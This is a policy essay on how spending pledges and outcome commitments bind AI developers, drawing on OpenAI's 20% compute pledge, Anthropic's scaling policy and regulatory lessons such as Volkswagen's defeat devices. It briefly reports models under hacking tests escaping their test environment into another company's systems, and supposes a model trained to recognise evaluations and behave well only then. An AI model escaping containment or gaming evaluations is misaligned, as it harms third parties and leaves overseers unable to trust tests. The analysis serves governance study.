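# Spending Pledges and Outcome Commitments as Ways of Binding AI Developers

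## Promises about resources and promises about results

AI developers have made many public promises about safety, most of them voluntary. In some, a company promises resources for safety work, such as money, staff or computing power. In others, it promises that its systems will meet certain conditions and says what it will do if they don't.

Two promises from 2023 show the difference between promising resources and promising results. In July, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). In September, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the protections around it. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still learned nothing about controlling such systems, whereas Anthropic could have kept its own while spending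 very little on research, if it was willing to pause training.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to sources familiar with OpenAI's safety team, the promised computing power never arrived. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

A spending pledge is a promise to devote a stated amount or share of resources to safety. An outcome commitment is a promise that a system will meet a safety standard, or that work will stop if it does not. Either one binds a developer only to the extent that it changes what the developer does once keeping the promise requires a sacrifice.

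### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power that goes into training, testing and running AI models. Engineers often count it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day come to 24,000 GPU-hours. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose public accounts of how AI companies use their compute. Because chips differ in speed, the proposal would convert time on every chip into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100.

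A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were frontier developers in late 2026.

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. In 2023, for example, OpenAI planned to deliberately train misaligned models, meaning models with aims their makers do not want, and test whether its detection methods caught them. Capabilities research makes models more capable, for instance by improving training algorithms or producing better training data.

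Much research improves both safety and capabilities, which matters a lot for spending pledges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the obvious example. OpenAI named it in 2023 as one of its techniques for aligning AI with human intent, but it also makes a model more useful to paying customers. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that makes models more able as capabilities compute, even if the work also helps safety. A developer doing its own accounting could just as easily call it safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that the distinction is hard to define crisply, but they think the exact line matters little so long as a company cannot use "non-capabilities" compute to make its models much more capable.

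A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse, theft or loss of control of a model less likely or less harmful. For example, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In 2023 Anthropic listed tasks that a model would have to complete in order to gather resources and survive without human help. It treated a 50% success rate across these tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and spread. That rate is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers further duties.

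A model could cross Anthropic's threshold for dangerous knowledge and still be fit for release, because Anthropic evaluated abilities and safeguards differently. It disregarded safety training in its capability thresholds, because a thief could probably remove that training from a stolen model for less than 1% of the original training cost. When it tested safeguards, it left the protections switched on and checked whether experts could still extract dangerous help.

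### Five parts of a binding promise

A promise meant to bind needs a quantity or condition, a way to measure it, someone who checks, a consequence for breach, and a rule for changing it. OpenAI's 2023 announcement contained only the first of these, a quantity. The later sections cover these five parts for both kinds of promise.

A safety share is the compute or money spent on safety work divided by a stated total, so it depends on what counts as safety work and which total is used. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 4% on other research, and 4% on classifiers that monitor for misuse. The rest mostly serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety work, the company's safety share is 4% of its total compute, about 6% of its research compute, or 8% of its total compute if the classifiers also count.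 Whether the company kept a pledge of "6% for safety" would depend on which of these measures it meant.

Outcome commitments also depend on words that need interpretation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so somebody has to decide how much help is significant.

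Compute looks easier to measure than results. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify today or in the near future, by examining features such as operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Counting chip-hours gives the total compute used, but checking a spending pledge also requires knowing what the chips were working on. The count is useless unless someone has defined what to count, and one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never had clear metrics for its 20% pledge.

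Dangerous abilities are also hard to measure. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

Developers often check their own compliance. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave this job to a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report quarterly to the board and to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body. Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor instead. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Second key update* that 12 companies had published their own safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and that outsiders found the commitments in them difficult to verify.

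The consequences for breaking a pledge are usually its weakest part. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division xAI signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies added deadlines. Each would set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company that misses a date risks embarrassment, and perhaps a less friendly government, since the accord refers vaguely to future laws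 or regulations.

Dean and Larsen would go further by having companies report their compute use, first through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and then, as soon as possible, through a channel with real liability for misreporting, such as financial disclosures.

A developer can also set a consequence for itself if it breaks a commitment. Anthropic said in 2023 that if a model overshot a threshold during training, the company would lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. This is a real sacrifice, but it repairs the damage more than it punishes the breach, and the company itself decides whether the model overshot the threshold.

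Finally, a promise needs a rule for changing it, because some promises about a fast-moving technology will turn out to be mistaken. Under Anthropic's original rule, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the change before it took effect. Anthropic also anticipated loosening the policy in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A rule like this makes revision slower and more visible, but it cannot stop a determined board, as the end of the pause commitment in 2026 shows.

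### Inputs, actions and results

Spending pledges and outcome commitments are harder to tell apart than the opening example suggests. Developers can promise inputs, actions or results. Inputs are the compute, money, people and hours a developer puts in. Actions are what it does with them, such as running a test, installing a classifier or halting a training run. Results are what is then true of the system or the world, for example that thieves cannot steal the model.

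A single safety aim usually has all three. The table breaks down three documents from 2023 to 2025. The developers worded some entries as goals or expectations and others as firm promises.

| Aim | Input | Action | Result | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control AI much smarter than people | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | Build an automated alignment researcher and stress-test the methods behind it | The core technical problems solved within four years | OpenAI, 2023 |
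| Prevent catastrophic misuse of a released model | At least many dozens of hours of expert attack testing per topic | Run the tests; keep records of use for at least 30 days | Experts fail to extract help that significantly enables a catastrophe | Anthropic, 2023 |
| Keep model weights from thieves | Roughly 5–10% of employees in security and related work | Access controls, supply-chain checks, monitoring, audits | High protection against most attackers | Anthropic, 2025 |

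A developer can write the same safeguard as a promise to do something or as a promise to achieve a result, and the choice changes what counts as a breach. A company that promises only to red-team a system, which means having experts attack it to find its weaknesses, keeps that promise by holding the exercise, whatever the experts find. In 2023 Anthropic went further and promised not to deploy its next class of models if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

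The security standard of 2025 is harder to classify. It is stated as a result, high protection against most attempts to steal the weights. But to show that it had met the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy a list of criteria that consists largely of methods, along with the expected share of staff. If the company did everything on the list and a criminal group stole the weights anyway, it would have met the criteria but failed to achieve the stated result. There is a good reason for the list, since a year without a known theft may only mean that nobody tried or that nobody noticed. When a result is this hard to observe, whoever checks it will tend to rely on the methods, and an outcome commitment starts to work like a promise to follow a procedure.

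A conditional pause combines the groups in another way. The developer promises to stop or delay training or release if a model crosses a capability threshold and the required safeguards are missing, so a measured result triggers an action. The promise also involves money, because a company that cannot afford to stop probably won't. Anthropic therefore promised in its 2023 policy to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

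How long such a pause lasts, and so how much it may cost the developer, depends on the condition the developer has set for ending it. If the condition is a checklist of known security measures, the developer can always end the pause with enough time and effort. If the developer must demonstrate that the model is safe, the pause could last indefinitely, because there may be no known way to do that. Anthropic acknowledged that its higher safety levels might call for "research or technical breakthroughs".

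The dated pledges under the White House accord mostly concern inputs and actions. The companies will form a team, hire an auditor, announce a timetable, adopt internal standards and aim to hold a board-level review. None of these pledges sets a required level of safety for a model, although the internal standards might once the companies have written them.

Some proposals deliberately combine resources and results. IFP, a think tank, suggests setting thresholds for the automation of AI research. Exceeding them would trigger incentives to move compute and talent into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI, so a measured result would change how resources are used. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals it now publishes, so that a promise about resources would support hoped-for results.

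### Three questions

A developer can evade either a spending pledge or an outcome commitment without telling an outright lie. It can meet a spending target by counting existing or unrelated work as safety spending. It can meet an outcome target by choosing an easy test, or by declining to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

An auditor verifying a pledge of compute can add up usage records, but must then judge what each project was for. Evaluations used to verify a promise about results test for dangerous abilities directly, but they can miss abilities that the testers failed to bring out.

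The most important question is which kind of promise produces more safety, and good answers to the other two questions do not settle it. Even if an audit confirms that a company used a fifth of its compute for safety research, that research could lead nowhere. A pause could also be perfectly enforced for several months while nobody finds a better safeguard and a less careful competitor catches up.

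## What regulators have learned about prescribing means or results

Governments had to choose between demanding effort and demanding results long before AI developers did. A government that wants cleaner air can order every carmaker to fit catalytic converters, which make exhaust less toxic, or it can set an emissions limit and let each carmaker decide how to meet it.

An order to fit the converter is a means standard, a rule about what a firm must do or use. The emissions limit is a performance standard, a rule about what result a firm must achieve, by whatever method it chooses. AI developers mostly write their own promises and can withdraw them, which carmakers can't do with a law. But measurement problems contribute a lot to the failures of both kinds of rule, and AI developers face the same problems.

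### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage they target. Means standards, which they call technology-based regulation, target what the firm does. Performance standards target its output, including side effects such as pollution and injuries. Management-based rules target its planning by requiring it to plan for its own risks, and usually also to follow the plan and document it.

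American meat inspection shows why a government might want a management-based rule. For most of the twentieth century, federal inspectors checked carcasses by looking at them and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to review their production step by step, identify where contamination could occur, and set a limit at each point where they could control it. A plant that breaches a limit must find and remove the cause, and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors can review the plant's plan and records, but the plant can start without their approval.

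Some management-based rules require very little beyond a plan. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify them. Firms do not have to carry out their plans, and the public cannot read them.

In practice, rules that prescribe means and rules that prescribe results differ by degree. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) compares two rules for vegetation beside railway tracks. One requires that it not become a fire hazard, and the other that it be kept at least three feet from the tracks. Both are performance standards, but the three-foot rule leaves much less room for the railway's discretion or for disputes with the inspector.

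According to Coglianese and Lazer, two conditions determine which type of regulation is likely to work. The first is how similar the regulated firms are to one another and how little they change over time. If they all work in much the same way and their technology is stable, a government only has to find a good method once. The second is how much it costs to measure the result, or something closely correlated with it.

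| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Means standard or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Means standard | Management-based rule |

Coglianese and Lazer present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A management-based rule still fails if firms write plans that ignore the public's interests, or write good plans and do not follow them. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) describes a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems under the new inspection system from January 2001. Inspectors did not act, and in the summer of 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak.

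Frontier AI belongs mostly in the bottom right of the table, because the technology changes quickly and its dangers are hard to measure. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires are close to management-based rules, and so are the policies that developers wrote for themselves before it. A developer that promises a conditional pause is doing roughly what a meat plant does when it sets a limit and holds back meat that breaches it, except that food scientists already know a lot about how to kill bacteria.

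Some parts of AI safety belong elsewhere in the table. Protecting valuable files from theft is an old problem with many well-known methods, so prescribing security measures makes more sense than prescribing ways to control a model with aims of its own.

### The case for performance standards

A firm usually knows more about its own business than a government does, so it can find the cheapest way to reach a given result and switch when a better way comes along. A means standard can lock in a method that was good when officials chose it but is out of date ten years later. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) adds an argument about fairness. When a government requires one technology, it guarantees a market to whoever sells it, so firms have a reason to lobby for their own.

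Performance standards can also lead firms to develop technology that does not exist yet. In 1970 the US Congress set car emissions limits that no available technology could meet, and as Montgomery and colleagues recount, carmakers ended up putting catalytic converters in every car sold in the country. An outcome commitment could likewise produce new AI safeguards if a developer had to invent one before it could release a model. Montgomery and colleagues advise regulators to avoid forcing technology this way where possible, because the costs can be high, particularly for small firms.

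The savings can be larger still when the required result varies from firm to firm. Suppose two factories must together cut their pollution by 100 tonnes, and a tonne costs $10 to cut at the first and $50 at the second. If each has to cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $3,000. If the second factory instead pays the first to make the whole cut, the total cost is $1,000 and pollution falls by the same amount. Tradable permits allow this kind of deal, and a tax on each tonne has a similar effect. In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Coglianese count both as performance standards and report that research has generally confirmed the savings.

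American presidents of both parties have accepted these arguments. Since 1993, an executive order has required federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and in 2003 the White House budget office called performance standards "generally superior".

Performance standards have another advantage, which regulators and researchers raised at a workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarise. A means standard can hide how little anyone knows about its effects. If a rule requires only that a building have a certain type of sprinkler, nobody has to say how many people would survive a fire there. A performance standard makes the government state what result it wants and, ideally, how it will know whether that result has been achieved.

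These arguments are mostly theoretical. Bennear and Coglianese knew of no systematic study that compared the costs and benefits of an ordinary performance standard with those of a means standard for the same problem. The few studies of individual performance standards are not very encouraging. In one, cited by Montgomery and colleagues, Auffhammer and Kellogg found that flexible American rules on gasoline content did not reduce ozone pollution.

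### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand replaced rigid building rules with performance standards in 1991. The new law set broad goals, such as preventing injuries and the spread of fire, and let builders choose how to meet them. According to Bennear and Coglianese, the standards covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing, so builders could comply with cheaper materials that did not keep out the rain. By the mid-1990s, apartment blocks and expensive houses with certain kinds of synthetic cladding were leaking, and many later rotted.

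The checks were weak too. May reports that the law did not require inspections during construction. Private certifiers could approve a building, and local authorities had to accept their certificates. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the local authorities could judge how the new cladding would perform. Developers could choose a lenient town to build in and then choose between its officials and a private certifier, and May calls the result a race to the bottom.

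Estimates of the damage grew for years. Reports that May drew on in 2004 put it at up to 18,000 homes and numerous multi-unit buildings. According to *Regulating the Building Industry*, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers gave a range of 22,000 to 89,000 dwellings in 2009, with a consensus figure of 42,000 at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. An expert panel that included surveyors and a homeowners' association preferred the top of the range and put the cost at almost NZ$23 billion, though Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that officials thought this was probably too high.

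Cladding similar to New Zealand's also leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive, so May rejects the conclusion that New Zealand should have told builders exactly what to do. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until the code was revised, and American owners sued the manufacturers, but in New Zealand the problem worsened until it became a crisis. May blames the government, which wanted to reduce its own role and did not want to pay for checking. Two official inquiries recommended keeping performance standards.

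New Zealand is still deciding who should pay for bad building work. At present an owner can recover the whole loss from any party that shares the blame, which has often left local councils paying for it. A bill that passed its first reading in July 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). It would also require warranties on most new homes and insurance for the professionals who design them, which would give insurers that have to pay for leaks a good reason to look for them early.

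### Diesel engines and the law of the test

The New Zealand standards omitted something important. The standard that Volkswagen evaded covered the right pollutants, nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog, but officials checked compliance in a laboratory.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to sense when a test was under way. The emissions controls worked in "exemplary fashion" during the test, and the engine then switched to a mode that controlled pollution much less well (Cockerill, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, 2026). *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that on the road the cars exceeded the legal standard more than 40 times over. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company. Officials' own tests missed it, and it came to light after a small non-profit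 group paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road (Coglianese, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2015).

American regulators had seen this before with truck engines in the 1990s. The engines had to pass a laboratory test at a set of speeds and loads. Manufacturers programmed them to pass it but, after some time on the open road, to save fuel while polluting more. Coglianese and Nash put the extra pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and say it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, without accepting that they had installed illegal "defeat devices".

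A firm can also design its product around a test without cheating. About 1.6 million British car owners sued other manufacturers, alleging that their diesel cars controlled pollution well in the test but less well outside it. They alleged about 40 different devices, only about seven of which were supposed to recognise the test itself. Some reduced emissions control outside a certain range of temperatures. In July 2026 the High Court rejected most of the main allegations. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), the court held that a defeat device must have the intentional or impermissible purpose of making the controls work differently when the car senses the test. The owners' lawyers said this was a much narrower reading of the law than elsewhere in Europe. In October the court refused permission to appeal, according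 to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

On the British reading, a car can legally pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. A developer that trains a model to recognise an evaluation and behave well in it would be doing what Volkswagen did, and most people would call that cheating. But a developer that works hard on the dangers its published evaluations cover and neglects the others may still have met its outcome commitment as written.

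### Where a spending pledge fits

A spending pledge is less closely tied to results than an ordinary means standard. A rule requiring catalytic converters specifies a device known to clean exhaust, whereas a pledge of 20% of a company's compute specifies only an amount. A carmaker could keep a similar pledge to spend 20% of its budget on clean air without fitting any converters.

A spending pledge, like a performance standard, lets the firm choose its method, but it doesn't require any result. Under a performance standard, the firm gets that freedom in exchange for a result that somebody can check.

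Inputs can still be a useful measure. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it, such as the fuel it burns, without installing a detector. This works because chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide the fuel produces. Nobody knows of a similar relation between GPU-hours of safety research and the safety of a model.

The best argument for a spending pledge is that sometimes nothing more specific is possible. A government can't require a method that nobody has invented, and a developer can't guarantee that it will invent one by a certain date, but it can control how much it spends on trying. So a spending pledge suits open research problems better than known safeguards, which a developer can promise to install.

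### Why rare disasters are hard to regulate by results

Performance standards work best when the bad result happens often enough to measure. Regulators can measure a factory's smoke every day, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never.

Suppose one company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster every year and another has a 0.1% chance, and that the years are independent. The riskier company has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a disaster, and the safer company has about a 99% chance (0.999¹⁰). After ten years, neither company will probably have had a disaster, even though one is ten times as likely to cause one in any given year.

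An observer therefore learns very little from a clean record. Someone who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be the safe one or the risky one should, after ten clean years, raise the probability that it is the safe one from 50% to about 52%. Reaching 95% would take about 325 clean years.

Regulators can estimate the average firm's risk more easily in a large industry. A hundred companies that each had a 1% annual risk of disaster would have about one disaster a year between them, compared with one every ten years if the risk were 0.1%. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they change their models so often that last year's record may be a poor guide to this year's risk. And if a disaster would be bad enough, it is unacceptable to wait for even one to happen in order to estimate the risk.

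Regulators respond by predicting results or by measuring something else. Fire engineers use computer models to estimate whether people would get out of a burning building, which requires guessing how people behave when they hear an alarm. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe warned that such models invite "legitimate self-delusion". A firm that builds its own model can interpret the data so that its plans look safe, without lying.

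Regulators can instead track a proxy, an event that happens more often than the disaster and tends to go with it. American nuclear regulators count unplanned reactor shutdowns, among other things. A shutdown is not dangerous in itself, but a plant with many of them may have deeper problems, and officials can step in before an accident. One agency at the workshop regularly rated the risk at each firm, asked for corrections after two bad ratings in a row, and took more control of the riskiest facilities.

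Proxies don't replace close inspection. May reports that inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections of a typical two-reactor plant. He also says security and emergency planning are extremely difficult to assess with the methods nuclear regulators use to rank risks. When congressional auditors asked the regulator's staff about the new oversight system, 60% of those who responded thought it would reduce safety margins.

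AI evaluations are proxies too. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen measures an ability that might lead to a disaster, and testers can run it before release. In one way it is a less reliable proxy than a reactor shutdown, because nobody has the kind of experience with advanced AI failures that nuclear engineers have built up over decades with plant failures.

### What happens to work that nobody counts

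A proxy can also change the behaviour of the people it measures. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A teacher, for example, can raise test scores and encourage curiosity. If the school pays for test scores, each hour spent on curiosity costs the teacher money, so the teacher spends more time on tests and less on curiosity. The school may end up worse off than if it had paid a flat salary.

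In an invented example, a developer has ten safety engineers, who can either work on passing a published set of safety tests or search for dangers that nobody has written a test for. On either job, the first engineer adds 10 units of safety, the second 9, the third 8, and so on, because the most useful work comes first. A manager who cares only about safety will put five engineers on each job.

Suppose the manager also gets a reward worth 6 units for each engineer working on the tests, perhaps because good scores please customers and governments. Moving one engineer from the search to the tests now loses the 6 units from the fifth searcher but gains 11, which is 5 from the sixth tester plus the reward of 6. So the manager keeps moving engineers until eight work on the tests.

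| Reward per engineer on the tests | Engineers on tests / search | Safety from tests | Safety from search | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 / 2 | 52 | 19 | 71 |
| 12 | 10 / 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

Anyone who looks only at the tests will see an improvement from 40 to 52, but the total has fallen from 80 to 71. Doubling the reward improves the test results further and reduces the total to 55.

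The effect of the reward depends on what the manager would have done without it. The manager in this example already cared about safety. If another manager would have put all ten engineers on new products, a reward large enough to move them to the tests would raise total safety from 0 to 55. Targets are therefore most useful for careless developers and can do harm at careful ones. Unfortunately, careful developers are probably more likely to volunteer for targets.

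Performance standards have produced this kind of neglect in ordinary products. Coglianese gives two examples in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, and some left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags to protect people of that size, and some of these killed children and small adults in minor accidents. Regulators eventually added tests of whether adults could open the bottles and used dummies of different sizes in air bag tests.

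A spending pledge measures how much compute or money goes to projects labelled as safety, not whether the projects are any good. A compute quota also favours research that needs a lot of compute. A company short of its target near the end of the year could fill the gap with one enormous training run, while a researcher who carefully reads a model's outputs for signs of deception would add almost nothing to the total. Safety work outside the quota could also suffer if managers in the rest of the company decide that safety is now another department's job.

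An outcome commitment measures a developer by whether it passes the evaluations named in its policy. A developer that has promised to pause over biological weapons risks therefore has a reason to put its best evaluators on biology, and fewer on a danger that its policy doesn't mention. Early air bags had the same problem, but they did protect the people they were tested for. Similarly, a developer that works only on its named tests will probably get some protection against the dangers they cover, if the tests are reasonably good, while one that works only on its spending target might get none.

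Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer can limit the damage by weakening the reward for the counted task. It can also give the counted and uncounted tasks to different people, so that nobody gives up a bonus by doing the uncounted work. An AI developer could split the tasks by having one team run the required evaluations and a second team look for unexpected dangers. The second team's budget and salaries would not depend on the test results.

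Holmström and Milgrom's model also implies that tougher enforcement has a drawback. A pledge with no penalty for breaking it will hardly change how a company divides its work, for better or worse. If a government started fining developers for missing a compute quota, they would take the quota much more seriously and have more reason to neglect whatever it left out.

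## How a pledge of a fixed share works, and what became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

Before anyone could fine a developer for missing a safety quota, they would have to work out how big the quota was. For a pledge of a fixed share, the size depends on what counts as safety work, what total the share is taken from, what period the pledge covers and who receives the resources. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% was clear about some of these terms and vague about others, and the dispute over whether the company kept the pledge is largely about the vague ones.

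### The parts of a share

The numerator is whatever the company counts as safety work. A narrow definition might include only research on controlling future systems, while a broad one might add chatbot filters, testing before release, protection against hackers and research on bias. Developers already do a lot of this work, so a pledge with a broad definition can require little or no change. A company that already spends 12% of its compute on work it could call safety has to add only 8 percentage points to reach 20%, and a company already at 20% has to add nothing.

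The denominator matters just as much, as another of OpenAI's 20% figures shows. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. OpenAI then started monitoring much more of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). So 100 GPU-hours of monitored inference need about 20 more for the monitors. If monitored inference made up a tenth of all OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take about 2% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the company did not say what the real fraction was.

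It is also hard to decide whether to count monitoring in the numerator. Monitoring is certainly safety spending, but it is a running cost that rises as the company uses its models more, and nobody may learn anything from it about controlling the next model. A developer could count it towards a pledge of "20% for safety", but perhaps not towards one of "20% for safety research".

The share can be measured over a quarter, a year or several years. If only the total over several years matters, the company can leave nearly all the spending to the last year, and nobody can show before then that it has broken its pledge.

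The choice of recipient affects who will notice a shortfall. If a company promises compute to a named team, its members know what they are owed and can complain when it doesn't arrive. If the promise is to a problem, or to "safety", no particular group expects the compute. However, the looser wording lets the company move compute to whichever team can make the best use of it.

The unit used to measure a share can also be misleading. If a company with 100 chips gives its safety team the six oldest, and those run at a third of the speed of the rest, the team has 6% of the chips but only about 2% of the compute.

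### What OpenAI promised

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, its name for the problem of ensuring that AI much smarter than people follows human intent.

The pledge was therefore a share of a fixed quantity, the compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement. Jan Leike led the new Superalignment team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In August 2023 he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. A sceptical listener had asked whether a fifth of that would soon be small compared with the company's growing total. Leike didn't dispute that the total would grow, but he thought the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and said it was a lot more than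 a threefold increase.

The pledge covered a fairly narrow range of work. OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. This most naturally means that none of the existing work counted towards the 20%.

It was less clear who would receive the compute. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI introduced the new team and the compute in the same sentence, and said the compute was for "this effort". Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Leike said the compute was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", which could mean either the team or the wider work. He told 80,000 Hours more plainly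 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then use most of the compute.

OpenAI gave a period of four years but no schedule. It made sense not to spend the compute evenly, because the plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it a great deal. Leike told AXRP that he wanted to know within two years which techniques might make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it within three. He also told 80,000 Hours that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale. Most of the compute would therefore be used late, once there was an automated researcher to run on it. This made it hard to tell, in the first few years, whether the compute would come later or not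 at all.

### What growth does to a fixed stock

Imagine a company that has secured 100 units of compute when it makes its pledge. It uses 100 units in the first year and then triples its use every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. Over four years it uses 4,000 units. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units, or 0.5% of the four-year total. A fifth of each year's use adds up to 800 units, which is 40 times as much.

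The table compares four readings of "20% over four years". The third row shows the case where the original machines can supply 100 units a year and safety researchers get a fifth of those units every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of four years' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the stock, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
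| A fifth of the stock, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the original machines, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of each year's use | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

Waiting makes the pledge much easier to keep. In the second row, the company provides 17 units in the fourth year, when they are only 0.6% of its annual use, whereas they would have been 17% in the first year.

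Counting compute on order, as Leike did, raises the amount. If the company had already ordered the 300 units for its second year, the stock would be 400 units and a fifth of it would be 80, which is still only 2% of the four-year total.

Growth on this scale is realistic. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, which means its compute was growing faster than the world's.

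A shrinking share matters if progress on safety depends on safety's share of compute rather than on the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical model of how a developer might divide its compute between research, safety and customers, assumes that it does. On that assumption, the 5 units a year in the table's first row do less for safety as they fall from 5% of the company's compute to 0.2%. Leike's comparison with past spending makes more sense if the amount matters, because an experiment that requires 5 units will require them however many the rest of the company is using.

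Each is probably true of some safety work. A researcher can study how one small model represents ideas for about the same cost every year. But someone also has to test and monitor each new generation of models, and this costs more as the models get larger and the company runs more copies. A fixed stock suits the first kind of work much better than the second.

The same model supports spending early. Moving compute from customers to safety work near the start of a period of rapid AI progress achieved nearly all the gains available from rules that could also cut capabilities research. Customers lost 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received over the period. The result relies on some strong simplifications, such as the assumption that the danger ends when the period does. But it conflicts with a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year, and a developer with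 such a schedule should at least have to explain why its research can't start sooner.

### Refused requests and a disbanded team

OpenAI's team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, elsewhere. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

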